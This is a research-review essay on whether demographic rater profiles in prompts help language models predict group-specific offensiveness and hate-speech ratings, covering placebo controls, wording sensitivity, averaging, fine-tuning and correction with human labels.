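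Occhipinti and colleagues tested models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on three English tasks and found that the larger ones did no better, but this may not hold for much larger models.

Amin and colleagues give the best reason to think that larger models could do better. Their models estimated a group's view about as accurately as small panels of its members did. People asked to guess the share of a group that would find a comment toxic tended to guess too low, while the models' estimates were less biased and some were too high. But Amin and colleagues scored estimates of a group's average rating, which is easier to estimate than the full distribution of its ratings. The result also doesn't show whether naming the group helped.

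Their more specific tests are consistent with the losses for minority groups. On DICES-350, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made larger errors as the group in the prompt became narrower, and its errors were larger for Black raters than for White raters. Human guessers significantly outperformed most of the models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people see differently. The study also compared Ministral 3 before and after the later stages of training, which made its estimates about ten times less variable but generally more biased. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar contrast between base and instruction-tuned models.

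Newer models also seem to start from high ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models available by spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without profiles. All nine marked signs of hatefulness in comments more readily than the median human rater did. A profile that raised their ratings further could therefore move those ratings away from the named group's, as it did with smaller models. The risk should be lower for the most capable models, which were generally closer to human raters in strictness.

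Their results also suggest that a single adjustment may not correct a model's strictness, because strictness varied with the target and the question. Relative to their own overall strictness, all nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. The models were also especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall strictness would predict to label it dehumanising or a call for violence. An adjustment that worked for one target and question could leave the model too strict or too lenient on another, so the same profile might help on some posts and do harm on others.

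## Whether the demographic content or the changed wording causes the shift

A conditioning effect is the difference between a model's ratings when the prompt contains a profile and its ratings when it doesn't. The two prompts also differ in length and phrasing, and language models often change their answers when someone adds or rewords irrelevant text. If ratings rise after an operator adds "You are a Black woman", the cause may be the change in wording rather than the race and gender mentioned.

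### Separating the content from the wording

One can split the change in a model's rating after adding group $g$'s profile in wording $w$ into four parts:

$$\Delta_{g,w}=a_w+d_g+h_{g,w}+e$$

Here $a_w$ is the effect of adding any personal description in wording $w$, $d_g$ is the effect of naming group $g$ that holds in every wording, $h_{g,w}$ is the effect of naming the group that appears only in wording $w$, and $e$ is random variation between runs. An operator who adds a profile hopes to get $d_g$, but comparing the results with the no-profile baseline measures the sum of all four terms.

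A placebo profile, which might give a house number instead of race and gender, helps to remove $a_w$. The ratings below are invented and use a five-point scale.

| Added to the prompt | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| A house number | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| "Black woman" | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Compared with no profile, the profile "Black woman" raises the rating by 0.5 points with one wording and 0.3 with the other. Compared with the placebo, it raises the rating by 0.2 points with both wordings, so more than half of the larger shift is not due to demographics.

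The placebo details must be irrelevant to the task. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated users, uses "punctual" as a control because punctuality is unrelated to a person's taste in design. Subtracting the White profile's shift from the Black profile's, as with the results of Occhipinti and colleagues, also removes $a_w$.

Shuffled profiles, like the shuffled groups in Orlikowski and colleagues' classifier, test whether it matters that the description is correct. Paraphrased templates reveal $h_{g,w}$, and repeated runs of the same prompt measure $e$. Kamruzzaman and colleagues averaged their results over three paraphrases, which reduces the influence of any one wording but doesn't show whether the three gave similar results.

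### Borrowed profiles and reworded prompts

Beck and colleagues ran the first large test of these questions, using 17 models that all date from 2023 or earlier. They took 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets (two of toxicity, two of hate speech and three of other tasks), had the models label each text under five rater profiles, and kept the majority label.

Only two of the datasets recorded the demographics of their raters. For the other five, Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from the raters of one of the toxicity datasets, who had never seen the texts, and so unintentionally ran a shuffled-profile test. With the raters' real profiles, accuracy on toxicity rose by 3 percentage points for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and by 5 for Meta's OPT-IML. With borrowed profiles on a different set of toxic comments, it rose by 3 and 6 points. Describing the actual raters therefore seems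 to have contributed little to these gains.

Majority voting is a more likely cause. The label with profiles was the majority of five answers, while the label without a profile was a single answer, and a majority of several imperfect answers is often more accurate than one. When Beck and colleagues instead compared single predictions with the label from the rater whose profile was in the prompt, accuracy on toxicity rose only from 43% to 44% for InstructGPT and from 42% to 45% for OPT-IML. Macro-F1 did not change for either model.

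They also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The table gives the share of labels that changed, for the two best models.

| Texts and labels | InstructGPT, no profile | InstructGPT, with profiles | OPT-IML, no profile | OPT-IML, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments, five levels of toxicity | 19% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| News comments, toxic or not | 5% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
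| Gab posts, hateful or not | 2% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Tweets, racism and sexism | 3% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

Labels changed about as often without profiles as with them, so profiles were not the main source of this instability. Removing the instruction, leaving only the text and any profile, changed far more labels. On the tweets, it changed 91% of OPT-IML's labels without profiles and 95% with them.

This instability makes small improvements hard to interpret. InstructGPT's macro-F1 on the Gab posts, averaged over the three formats, was 0.71 without profiles and 0.73 with them, but the score without profiles varied by 0.04 between formats. Beck and colleagues concluded that any experiment with demographic prompts needs a robustness analysis.

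### House numbers and star signs

In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues introduced the placebo comparison to this kind of research. They gave four models personal details, some culturally relevant and some not, and tested them on questions about culture and on neutral questions, such as those from exams. Every model except GPT-4 varied its answers significantly with both kinds of detail, on both kinds of question. A cultural background should not change the answer to an exam question, so the extra text itself probably caused much of that variation.

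Schäfer and colleagues applied the idea to offensiveness and politeness ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demographic prompt gave the gender, race, age, occupation and education of a real POPQUORN rater. The placebo prompt had the same sentence structure but gave a height, a star sign, a house number, something the person enjoys and a favourite colour. For each prompt, they measured the average absolute change in ratings compared with a prompt containing no such details.

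| Average change, in points on a five-point scale | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Star signs and house numbers changed the offensiveness ratings more than race, gender and age did. The two sets of attributes had nearly the same effect on the politeness ratings.

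The demographic content may still have had an effect, because absolute changes ignore direction. Suppose a profile raises the rating by one point on 20 of 100 posts, while a star sign raises it by one point on ten posts and lowers it by one point on ten others. The average absolute change is 0.20 in both cases, but only the profile makes the model stricter on average. Schäfer and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so part of each figure in the table may be variation that would appear between repeated runs of the same prompt.

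They argue that demographic effects are nevertheless more systematic, since the placebo results did not differ notably between, for example, one star sign and another. For offensiveness, their figures don't support this. Across star signs, GPT-4o's average change ranged from 0.21 for Gemini to 0.29 for Cancer. The range across racial groups with at least 100 ratings was only 0.18 to 0.22, and across age groups 0.16 to 0.22. The largest demographic figure, 0.29 for non-binary raters, is based on 124 ratings and is no higher than the figure for Cancer.

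The argument is stronger for politeness. Claude's ratings changed by 0.16 points for profiles aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, with a fairly steady rise in between. None of the five placebo details produced a range wider than 0.05. Claude therefore probably responded to age, or to something that goes with it, such as being retired. These are absolute changes from the baseline, so they don't show whether its ratings moved towards those of older people.

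### Different ways of naming the same group

A placebo doesn't show whether a demographic effect depends on how the prompt conveys the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts conveyed the user's race or gender through an explicit label, a first name or an earlier conversation with the model. Some used African American English as a cue for race.

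For each question, a cue's effect was measured as the change from the answer given with no cue, and these changes were then correlated across questions. The correlation was about 0.66 when different kinds of cue conveyed the same group and about 0.98 when the same kind of cue conveyed different groups. Whether the cue was a name or a dialect therefore affected the pattern of answers more than whether the group it conveyed was Black or White.

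The second figure overstates the similarity between groups because a correlation ignores any constant gap between them. If a Black name lowered every salary recommendation by $5,000 more than a White name did, the two sets of changes would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average answers, and found that the direction of the gap depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clear racial gaps in opposite directions. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

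Some cues barely convey the user's group, which is part of the explanation. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 guessed Black for 99.3% of users explicitly labeled as Black but for only 9.7% of those who wrote in African American English. Cues also carry information besides the group. The small OLMo 2 model never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Reading difficulty also varied between cues, and it predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

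Rater profiles in moderation usually contain explicit labels, which distinguished groups better than the other cues did (a correlation of 0.89 between groups). The advice questions also had answers that should not depend on anyone's race, whereas ratings of posts reasonably can. So these results are a reason not to treat one form of profile as representative of all, but they don't measure how unstable moderation ratings are.

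Even explicit labels can have very different effects in different sentences. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts from 47 papers into nine types, based on how a prompt introduces the person and how it names the group. A prompt might tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think of one, or present an interview in which the person states her race and gender. It might name the group with a plain label, with survey categories such as "gender 'female'", or indirectly with a name such as Ms. Garcia. The researchers tried two phrasings of each type on five open-weight models, which wrote self-descriptions and social media bios and answered opinion surveys.

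Asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions mainly in another language. When the same label appeared in an interview, the model wrote all of them in English. Many of the distinctive words in the self-descriptions and bios were stereotypical. Across all five models, interviews and names reduced the differences between groups in how many distinctive words appeared. The alternative phrasings made no significant difference to this measure in any model, so some changes of wording are harmless even when a change of format is not.

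On survey questions, the interview format also brought the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model closer to real groups' answers. With plain labels, the average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Lutz and colleagues recommend the format for simulating demographic groups.

That advice may not carry over to moderation. Occhipinti and colleagues reran their 23 models with an interview format based on this work, and the conditioning effect for instruction-tuned models fell by 0.020 on average. The effect became negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men, for whom it had been positive under the original wording. The loss for Black raters grew from 0.027 to 0.035. The new format hardly changed the results for base models, and profiles still helped them for every group.

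The two findings about interviews are compatible, because Lutz and colleagues compared persona prompts with each other, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared each persona prompt with a no-profile version. But the no-profile interview also left out the interviewer's request for the person to introduce themselves, so some of the 0.020 could come from that extra conversation. An interview in which the person gave a favourite colour instead of a race would have helped to separate the effect of the demographic content from that of the extra conversation.

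These figures combine offensiveness with politeness and intimacy, so they don't show how the format affected offensiveness alone. Still, the loss for Black raters appeared in two quite different templates, so it is unlikely to result from the wording of just one. The claim that profiles help majority groups is much weaker, since the benefit depended on the wording.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

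If wording often matters more than the group, the model may contain little information about how groups differ, or it may contain that information but not use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using Pew Research Center opinion surveys. In the paper's terms, demographic information is readable if a researcher can recover a group's views from the model's internal activity, faithful if groups with similar opinions have similar internal representations, and used if it affects the model's answers.

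To measure faithfulness, Robbani took 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, he calculated the distance between their real survey answers and the distance between the model's internal representations of them, then correlated the two sets of distances. The best of 1,024 small components inside the model reached a correlation of up to 0.63 on data not used to choose it. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32, and it depended heavily on the prompt template, ranging from 0.16 to 0.45.

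The model's answers reflected little of this knowledge. Replacing one group's whole description with another's brought the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In the instruction-tuned version, the improvement was 3.9% of the total error. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points.

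Robbani describes the answers as nearly unaffected by identity, but the measure used counts only movement towards the new group's real answers. A profile could change the answers a lot in other directions and still score close to zero. The result is therefore consistent with the many changed labels that Beck and colleagues saw, if profiles disturb a model's answers without giving it much information about the group.

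Predictions read directly from the model's internal representation were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still, so even the model's best internal information about groups was a poor substitute for asking people.

These results concern political and social opinions rather than judgements of posts, and the tests of whether the model uses the information it has cover only one small model family. The results don't rule out a demographic effect on offensiveness ratings, such as the gap between Black and White profiles that Occhipinti and colleagues found.

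### Treating like posts alike

If a platform uses one fixed prompt for every post, wording effects don't by themselves favour one author over another. But editing the prompt can change the verdicts. InstructGPT changed 4% of its toxic-or-not labels on news comments when Beck and colleagues paraphrased a prompt that contained profiles. At that rate, a paraphrase would change the verdict on 40,000 of every million posts, and an author could lose a post that the platform would have left up under the old wording. Removing the profiles would not solve this, since the rate without them was 5%. Current models may be less sensitive to wording, but an operator would have to test that.

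Varying the profile from post to post also makes differences in ratings hard to interpret. Suppose a platform uses a Muslim persona for posts about Muslims and a Catholic persona for posts about Catholics, and two posts make the same insult about the two groups. If their ratings differ, the cause could be a real difference between Muslim and Catholic raters, which the platform might want to respect, or $h_{g,w}$, the model's reaction to one group's name in that particular sentence. The platform could defend a removal to the post's author if it resulted from the first cause, but not the second, because then a paraphrase might reverse the decision.

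Before using a profile, an operator can test whether its demographic content or the changed wording causes the shift. The operator takes posts with reference ratings from the group, writes several paraphrases of the prompt, and runs each paraphrase more than once with the profile, with a placebo and with neither. If the profile brings the model's ratings closer to the group's than the placebo does in every paraphrase, it is probably adding demographic information. If it does so in only one paraphrase, that prompt happens to suit those posts, and the operator has little reason to expect it to work on others.

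## Whether reasoning, averaging or training makes demographic information useful

Supporters of demographic profiles can reply that most of these experiments only add a line to a prompt and take the model's first answer. A model might do better if it reasoned about how a group would read the post, if researchers averaged its answers over many raters, or if it trained on real people's ratings.

### A baseline, a shift and a final answer

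Wang and colleagues based their prompts on their equation, which splits a judgement into a shared baseline, a group's shift and a personal remainder. The model first estimates what share of a broad pool of people would find the post offensive. It then predicts whether the rater's group would find it more offensive than the pool would (+1), less offensive (−1) or about the same (0). Finally, it predicts whether the individual rater called the post offensive.

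The experiment compared three versions of the prompt. The first has no profile and doesn't ask for the shift. The second includes the rater's profile and asks for the shift immediately. The third also includes the profile, but the model must write one to three sentences about how the rater's group might read the post before it gives the shift. All three ask for brief notes on the post itself, so the comparison separates the effect of reasoning about the group from the effect of reasoning in general.

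The test data came from D3CODE (77 comments), DICES (134 conversations) and POPQUORN (150 comments). Wang and colleagues prompted nine models: seven Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 122 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the averages. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of offensive labels the model gets right and the share of inoffensive labels it gets right, so random guessing scores 0.5. The squared errors compare the model's predicted share of "offensive" answers with the share people gave.

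| | No profile | Profile only | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters, F1 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| Individual raters, balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Demographic groups, squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All raters of a post, squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Profiles barely improved predictions for individual raters, but they cut the squared error for all raters together by about a third. The typical error, which is the square root of that figure, fell from about 44 percentage points to 36. Reasoning about the group gave better predictions than the profile alone for individuals and for all raters together, but slightly increased the squared error for demographic groups.

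Wang and colleagues also trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on people's labels. These models predicted individuals' labels slightly worse with a profile and reasoning than with no profile (an F1 of 0.351 against 0.357), but their squared error for all raters fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

### Why averaging can reveal a small signal

Demographics explain little of the disagreement in these datasets. No single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation between raters of the same text in D3CODE (whose raters live in 21 countries), 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Wang and colleagues argue that personal differences hide such a small signal when researchers score a model one rater at a time.

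Let $p$ be the part of a rater's judgement that the post and the profile can explain, and $\varepsilon$ the personal remainder, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. For $n$ raters of one post, the model's average prediction $\bar{\hat y}$ misses the average rating $\bar y=\bar p+\bar\varepsilon$ by $(\bar{\hat y}-\bar p)-\bar\varepsilon$. If the remainders are independent of one another and of the model's predictions, the cross term disappears when one squares this and takes the expected value. The variance of an average of $n$ independent remainders is $n\sigma^2/n^2$, so

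$$E\big[(\bar{\hat y}-\bar y)^2\big]=E\big[(\bar{\hat y}-\bar p)^2\big]+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the model. In the invented example below, $\sigma^2$ is 0.20 and a profile reduces the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. The larger numbers of raters are close to the average numbers of raters per text in POPQUORN and DICES.

| Raters per post | Error with no profile | Error with profile | Reduction |
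|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 19% |
| 81 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 31% |

This is a fair criticism of studies that score profiles only against individuals, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In the example, the profile reduces the error by 0.01 in every row because $\sigma^2/n$ is the same with and without it. In the actual results, the reduction grew from about 0.03 for demographic groups to about 0.06 for all raters. Less noise can't produce a larger absolute gain, and knowledge of how groups differ can't do so directly. The baseline is the average of the whole pool, so the groups' shifts above and below it cancel out in the average of everyone's answers. A model that knew every group's shift perfectly should therefore have its clearest advantage at the group level.

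A more likely explanation is that the models had to answer yes or no. With no profile, the prompt for a post is the same for every rater, so the model tends to give the same answer each time and its average is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 40% of raters find a post offensive and the model always answers no. The squared error of its average is 0.16. If profiles make it answer yes for 30% of the raters, that error falls to 0.01, even if it picks those raters at random. Random picks would also lower its accuracy on individual raters from 60% to 54%. The trained models similarly became slightly worse at predicting individuals but much better at predicting averages.

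Wang and colleagues did not test shuffling the profiles among raters, which would show how much of the gain depends on using the right profile for each rater. Their other results suggest that an operator can get most of the benefit without profiles. Asking models directly for the share of people who would be offended, with no profile, gave a squared error of 0.065, about half that of averaging yes-or-no answers with profiles.

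Profiles also improved these stated shares, which is more surprising because the share for a broad pool shouldn't depend on which rater the prompt describes. For a single prompt, the squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.061 with a profile and 0.059 with reasoning, but neither change was statistically significant. Averaging the estimates from all the raters' prompts for a post reduced the error to about 0.05. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from averaging over many different prompts, and placebo profiles might produce some of that gain.

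Wang and colleagues think profiles remind models that people disagree. Without profiles, the models predicted that 37.1% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people, but the true share was 16.8%. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 25.6%. The improvement was largest on texts that split raters nearly evenly, as we would expect if they are right. However, any change that moved low estimates towards the middle would help most on those texts, even if the model had learned nothing about the groups.

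None of these averages shows that minority groups fare better. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for Black or Asian raters, for example. Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles moved models away from Black raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and the average across all raters could easily improve despite such a loss. The closest Wang and colleagues come to a breakdown is a test in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without any raters from five groups, including Brazilians and people over 50. Its squared error for groups was 0.310 on the missing groups and 0.255 on the rest. But that test pools five very different groups, and it measures the effect of missing training data more than the effect of a profile.

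Averaging also has a limit, which Amin and colleagues express in a formula for the average of $k$ estimates:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias that all the estimates share, $V$ is their variance and $\gamma$ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows. If a model overstates a group's offence by 15 points, averaging a thousand of its answers does not reduce that error. In the tests, repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, so averaging them helped little. Mixing models from different families reduced errors modestly, but the mixture was often worse than the best single model.

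### What reasoning about a group adds

The shifts the models gave are better evidence of demographic knowledge than the averages, because a model without that knowledge would get the direction of a shift right only by chance. When Wang and colleagues gave models a profile without asking for reasoning, the models answered 0 in the vast majority of cases. With reasoning, their shifts corresponded more closely to whether a group is generally stricter or more lenient than other raters.

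A harder test is whether a model can predict when a group will depart from its usual ratings. Raters in Japan, for instance, were generally less likely than others to call texts offensive. For one text on a historically sensitive subject, a trained model correctly predicted that most people would not be offended but that a Japanese rater would be. Across many such cases, however, only prompted models that reasoned about the group beat chance, and by less than four percentage points.

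So the models contain some information about the groups, but it has little influence on their final answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on POPQUORN by replacing the shifts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated with shifts it had generated for other, randomly chosen texts. F1 for individual raters rose from 0.458 to 0.500, when it should have fallen. Replacing the model's estimate of the pool's view with the true share raised F1 to 0.549, and using its estimate for a random text instead lowered F1 to 0.432. For this model, the estimate of how people in general would see the post mattered more than the estimate of how the rater's group would differ.

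Written reasoning can also rest on stereotypes. Wang and colleagues warn that the reasoning may infer an opinion from an identity even though the prompt forbids it, for example by suggesting that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. An operator can at least find the assumption when it is written down.

Amin and colleagues asked four models what share of a group would find a comment toxic, with the models' built-in reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning did not reliably help, and for non-binary people it could make the estimates considerably more biased. In the written reasoning, a model would begin by estimating how people would vote and end up deciding for itself whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which may explain these results. For example, if 30% of a group would call a joke toxic, a model that decides the joke counts as an insult might answer 80%.

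The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked models for a few sentences about how people's judgments would split, and switched off built-in reasoning in every model that allowed it except one. That prompt keeps the model focused on people's reactions. Longer reasoning without that structure seems to move models towards applying a rule, as a moderator would. Many newer models reason at length by default, so an operator can't assume that the structured prompt's modest gains will carry over to them.

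### Training on ratings from people with known profiles

A model that has not been trained for a task may misrepresent how groups differ. Fine-tuning, which here means training it further on ratings from real people, could correct this. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* compares prompting with fine-tuning. The table shows the change in AUC, in points out of 100, when the models received rater profiles.

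| Model | Measuring Hate Speech | POPQUORN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | −2.2 | −6.9 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | +1.8 | −8.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, prompted | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | +0.6 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | +0.5 | +2.4 |

Adding profiles lowered AUC in five of the six comparisons using prompted models and raised it in all four using fine-tuned ones. With profiles, the prompted Mistral model scored 46.6 on POPQUORN, slightly worse than guessing. The fine-tuned models are different from the prompted ones and much smaller, so the table doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect the same model. The largest gain was for the fine-tuned Qwen model on POPQUORN, which scored only 61.4 without profiles, less than the 66.1 of the Qwen2 model without fine-tuning.

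The gap between the two fine-tuned columns matters more. In Measuring Hate Speech, the test raters were not in the training data. POPQUORN had too few raters to separate them this way, so the same 262 people appeared in both the training and test data. A model could therefore learn to recognise particular people from their descriptions, as happened in Orlikowski and colleagues' study. An operator would usually be dealing with new people, for whom the evidence points to a gain of about half a point.

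Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree with this sceptical reading. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, they argue that earlier work missed the value of demographics by using one attribute at a time. They trained classifiers on full combinations of race, age, education, politics and other attributes. Their best model predicted individual hate speech labels with an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each rater separately and 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority labels.

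Most of that gain depends on the encoder, the software that converts the text into numbers. With two other common encoders, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and the model with demographics about 0.71. On toxicity, a gain of about 0.03 remained with both. The same raters also appear in the training and test data, so the models may again be recognising individuals. The models appeared to perform as well for minority groups as for everyone else, but Zhang and Çöltekin warn against relying on this because non-binary raters supplied only 64 of the hate speech labels in the test set.

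### Letting a profile act only when the text is unclear

Whether profiles help also depends on the posts. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* reports an experiment that split the Measuring Hate Speech data into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways, with different raters in each set. Demographics tended to help more when raters mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. Presumably, a model learns what hate speech looks like from clear examples, and the rater's identity then helps it predict ratings of disputed comments. The levels of agreement, the amount of training data and how many of the test raters' profiles had appeared in training together accounted for about 19% of the variation in how much demographics helped.

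The paper also includes the shuffled control missing from the work of Wang and colleagues. On one data split with unusually disputed test comments, real profiles raised a simple classifier's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while profiles shuffled among raters lowered it slightly, to 64.5. The small gain must therefore come from pairing each rater with their own profile. On a split with less disputed test comments, real profiles made no difference.

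This led to a design in which demographics can change a prediction only when the text leaves the model uncertain. A text classifier first produces a score $z_{\text{text}}$, the log odds that a rater will call the comment hateful. A separate component looks at the comment and the profile and proposes a correction $r$. The final score is

$$z=z_{\text{text}}+\alpha r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-\tau)/T}}.$$

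The gate $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the correction) to 1 (apply it fully). It depends on $u$, the text classifier's uncertainty, which is 0 when the classifier is sure and 1 when it is evenly split. The settings $\tau$ and $T$ determine where the gate opens and how abruptly. One of the paper's classifiers used 0.55 and 0.08. With those settings, a hypothetical correction of 0.5 would have these effects:

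| Probability of "hateful" from the text | Uncertainty $u$ | Gate $\alpha$ | Probability after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 13% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 52% |

The same profile reverses the verdict on the doubtful comment but not on the clear one. Compared with using the text alone, this design raised AUC by 0.2 to 0.3 points on Measuring Hate Speech and by 2.3 to 4.2 points on POPQUORN. The gains came mostly from comments that raters disagreed on and those the text classifier was unsure about. On comments that every rater labelled alike, the correction could make predictions worse.

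The gate accounts for only part of the benefit. Removing it from one classifier raised AUC slightly, from 87.4 to 87.5, but lowered recall by about a point. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the demographic correction separate from the text, whose much stronger signals could otherwise obscure it.

A gate of this kind would suit an operator who worries that profiles will interfere with easy decisions. It would not help where the text classifier is confident and wrong, as it often is when it over-flags harmless posts about minorities. If a classifier is 95% sure that a cheerful post by a gay author is hateful, for example, the profile of a rater who would recognise the joke has almost no effect.

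### What past ratings and attitudes tell a model

Demographics seem to add nothing once a model can learn from a person's own ratings. When Orlikowski and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B both a rater's ID number and demographic description, it did no better than with the ID alone. During training, the model can associate the ID with whatever it learns about that person, such as a dislike of swearing or a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

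IDs also helped the model predict how much raters would disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues compared the spread of its predictions with the spread of people's ratings, separately for texts that raters agreed on and texts they disputed. Disputed texts were harder for every version of the model, but IDs reduced the error on them the most. On every task except offensiveness, one of the five, the model with IDs did almost as well on disputed texts as on agreed ones.

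An ID is useless for somebody who has never rated anything, but a model may not need many ratings to learn about a person. Zhang and Çöltekin cite work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a personalised model significantly outperformed a general one when given a few of a person's ratings of highly controversial texts. Most of the improvement from jury learning also came from information about individuals.

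Raters' attitudes are another alternative to demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics when fine-tuning models. Similarly, Sap and colleagues found that raters' racist beliefs explained far more of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts than their race did. Whether someone minds swearing, for example, is more closely related to how they judge a post than their age is.

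These methods suit personal filters better than platform-wide rules. A platform that lets people filter their own feeds could ask each user to rate ten disputed posts and learn from the answers, without asking about their race or religion. A platform-wide rule is harder because the operator must also decide whose views should count, however accurately a model predicts individual ratings. Racist beliefs predict lenient ratings of anti-Black posts, which helps explain disagreement, but few operators would want a moderation model to reproduce those ratings.

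### Correcting estimates with a few labels from the group

Studies of human raters suggest a way to use judgements about a group without fully trusting them. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people what percentage of women or men would find a comment toxic. They used the same 120 comments as Amin and colleagues, half attacking women and half attacking men, and checked the guesses against women's and men's direct judgements.

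The guesses varied less than direct judgements, but they were biased: too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. When a guess and a direct judgement cost the same, asking members of the group directly was better at every budget. Guesses from outsiders did better only when a member's judgement cost much more and the budget was small. For example, when a member's judgement cost ten times as much as a guess, ten guesses from outsiders were more accurate than one judgement from a member. Asking outsiders to think about women and men at the same time reduced their bias.

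The best results on a small budget came from combining the two. Duan and colleagues assumed that each outsider has a typical bias on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. Their method estimates these biases, subtracts them and averages the corrected guesses. It then pulls the result towards one to three direct judgements from the group:

$$f_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\bar l+(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{old}}$$

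Here $f_{\text{old}}$ is the corrected average of the guesses, $\bar l$ is the share of the group's few direct judgements that call the comment toxic, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to those judgements. If outsiders' corrected guesses about women's views average 45%, both women asked directly call the comment toxic, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the estimate rises to 56%. The method then re-estimates the outsiders' biases from the new figure. With a large budget, asking the group directly was usually best.

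Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, apply a related idea to language models. Their method lets the model rate everything, collects a small number of human ratings and uses the differences to correct the model's average for each group. In a simplified form, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\left[\hat H_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i-\hat H_i)\right].$$

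Here $n_g$ is the number of text and rater pairs for the group, $\hat H_i$ is the model's rating, and $H_i$ is the person's. The indicator $\xi_i$ is 1 if the researchers collected the person's rating and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they would collect it. Dividing by $\pi_i$ lets them collect more ratings for groups the model gets wrong without giving those groups extra weight. If the model's average is 2.6 out of 5 and it rates comments 0.7 points higher than people do, the corrected average is 1.9.

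One test used GPT-5.2 on 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, grouped by the raters' age, and repeated each method 20 times. With persona prompts, the confidence interval for a group's average contained the true figure only 13.3% of the time, hardly better than the 11.7% with no profile. A few labelled examples in the prompt raised this to 53.3%, and correcting the model's estimates with human ratings raised it to 95%. For raters over 50, the average error fell from 28.4 percentage points with persona prompts to 5.2 with the correction, which used about 26 ratings from that age group.

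Mehrotra and colleagues directed more human ratings to the groups on which the model did worst. This slightly reduced the error for people over 50, but the average error across age groups was 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 when they chose ratings at random. An operator would have to decide whether the worst-served group or the overall average matters more.

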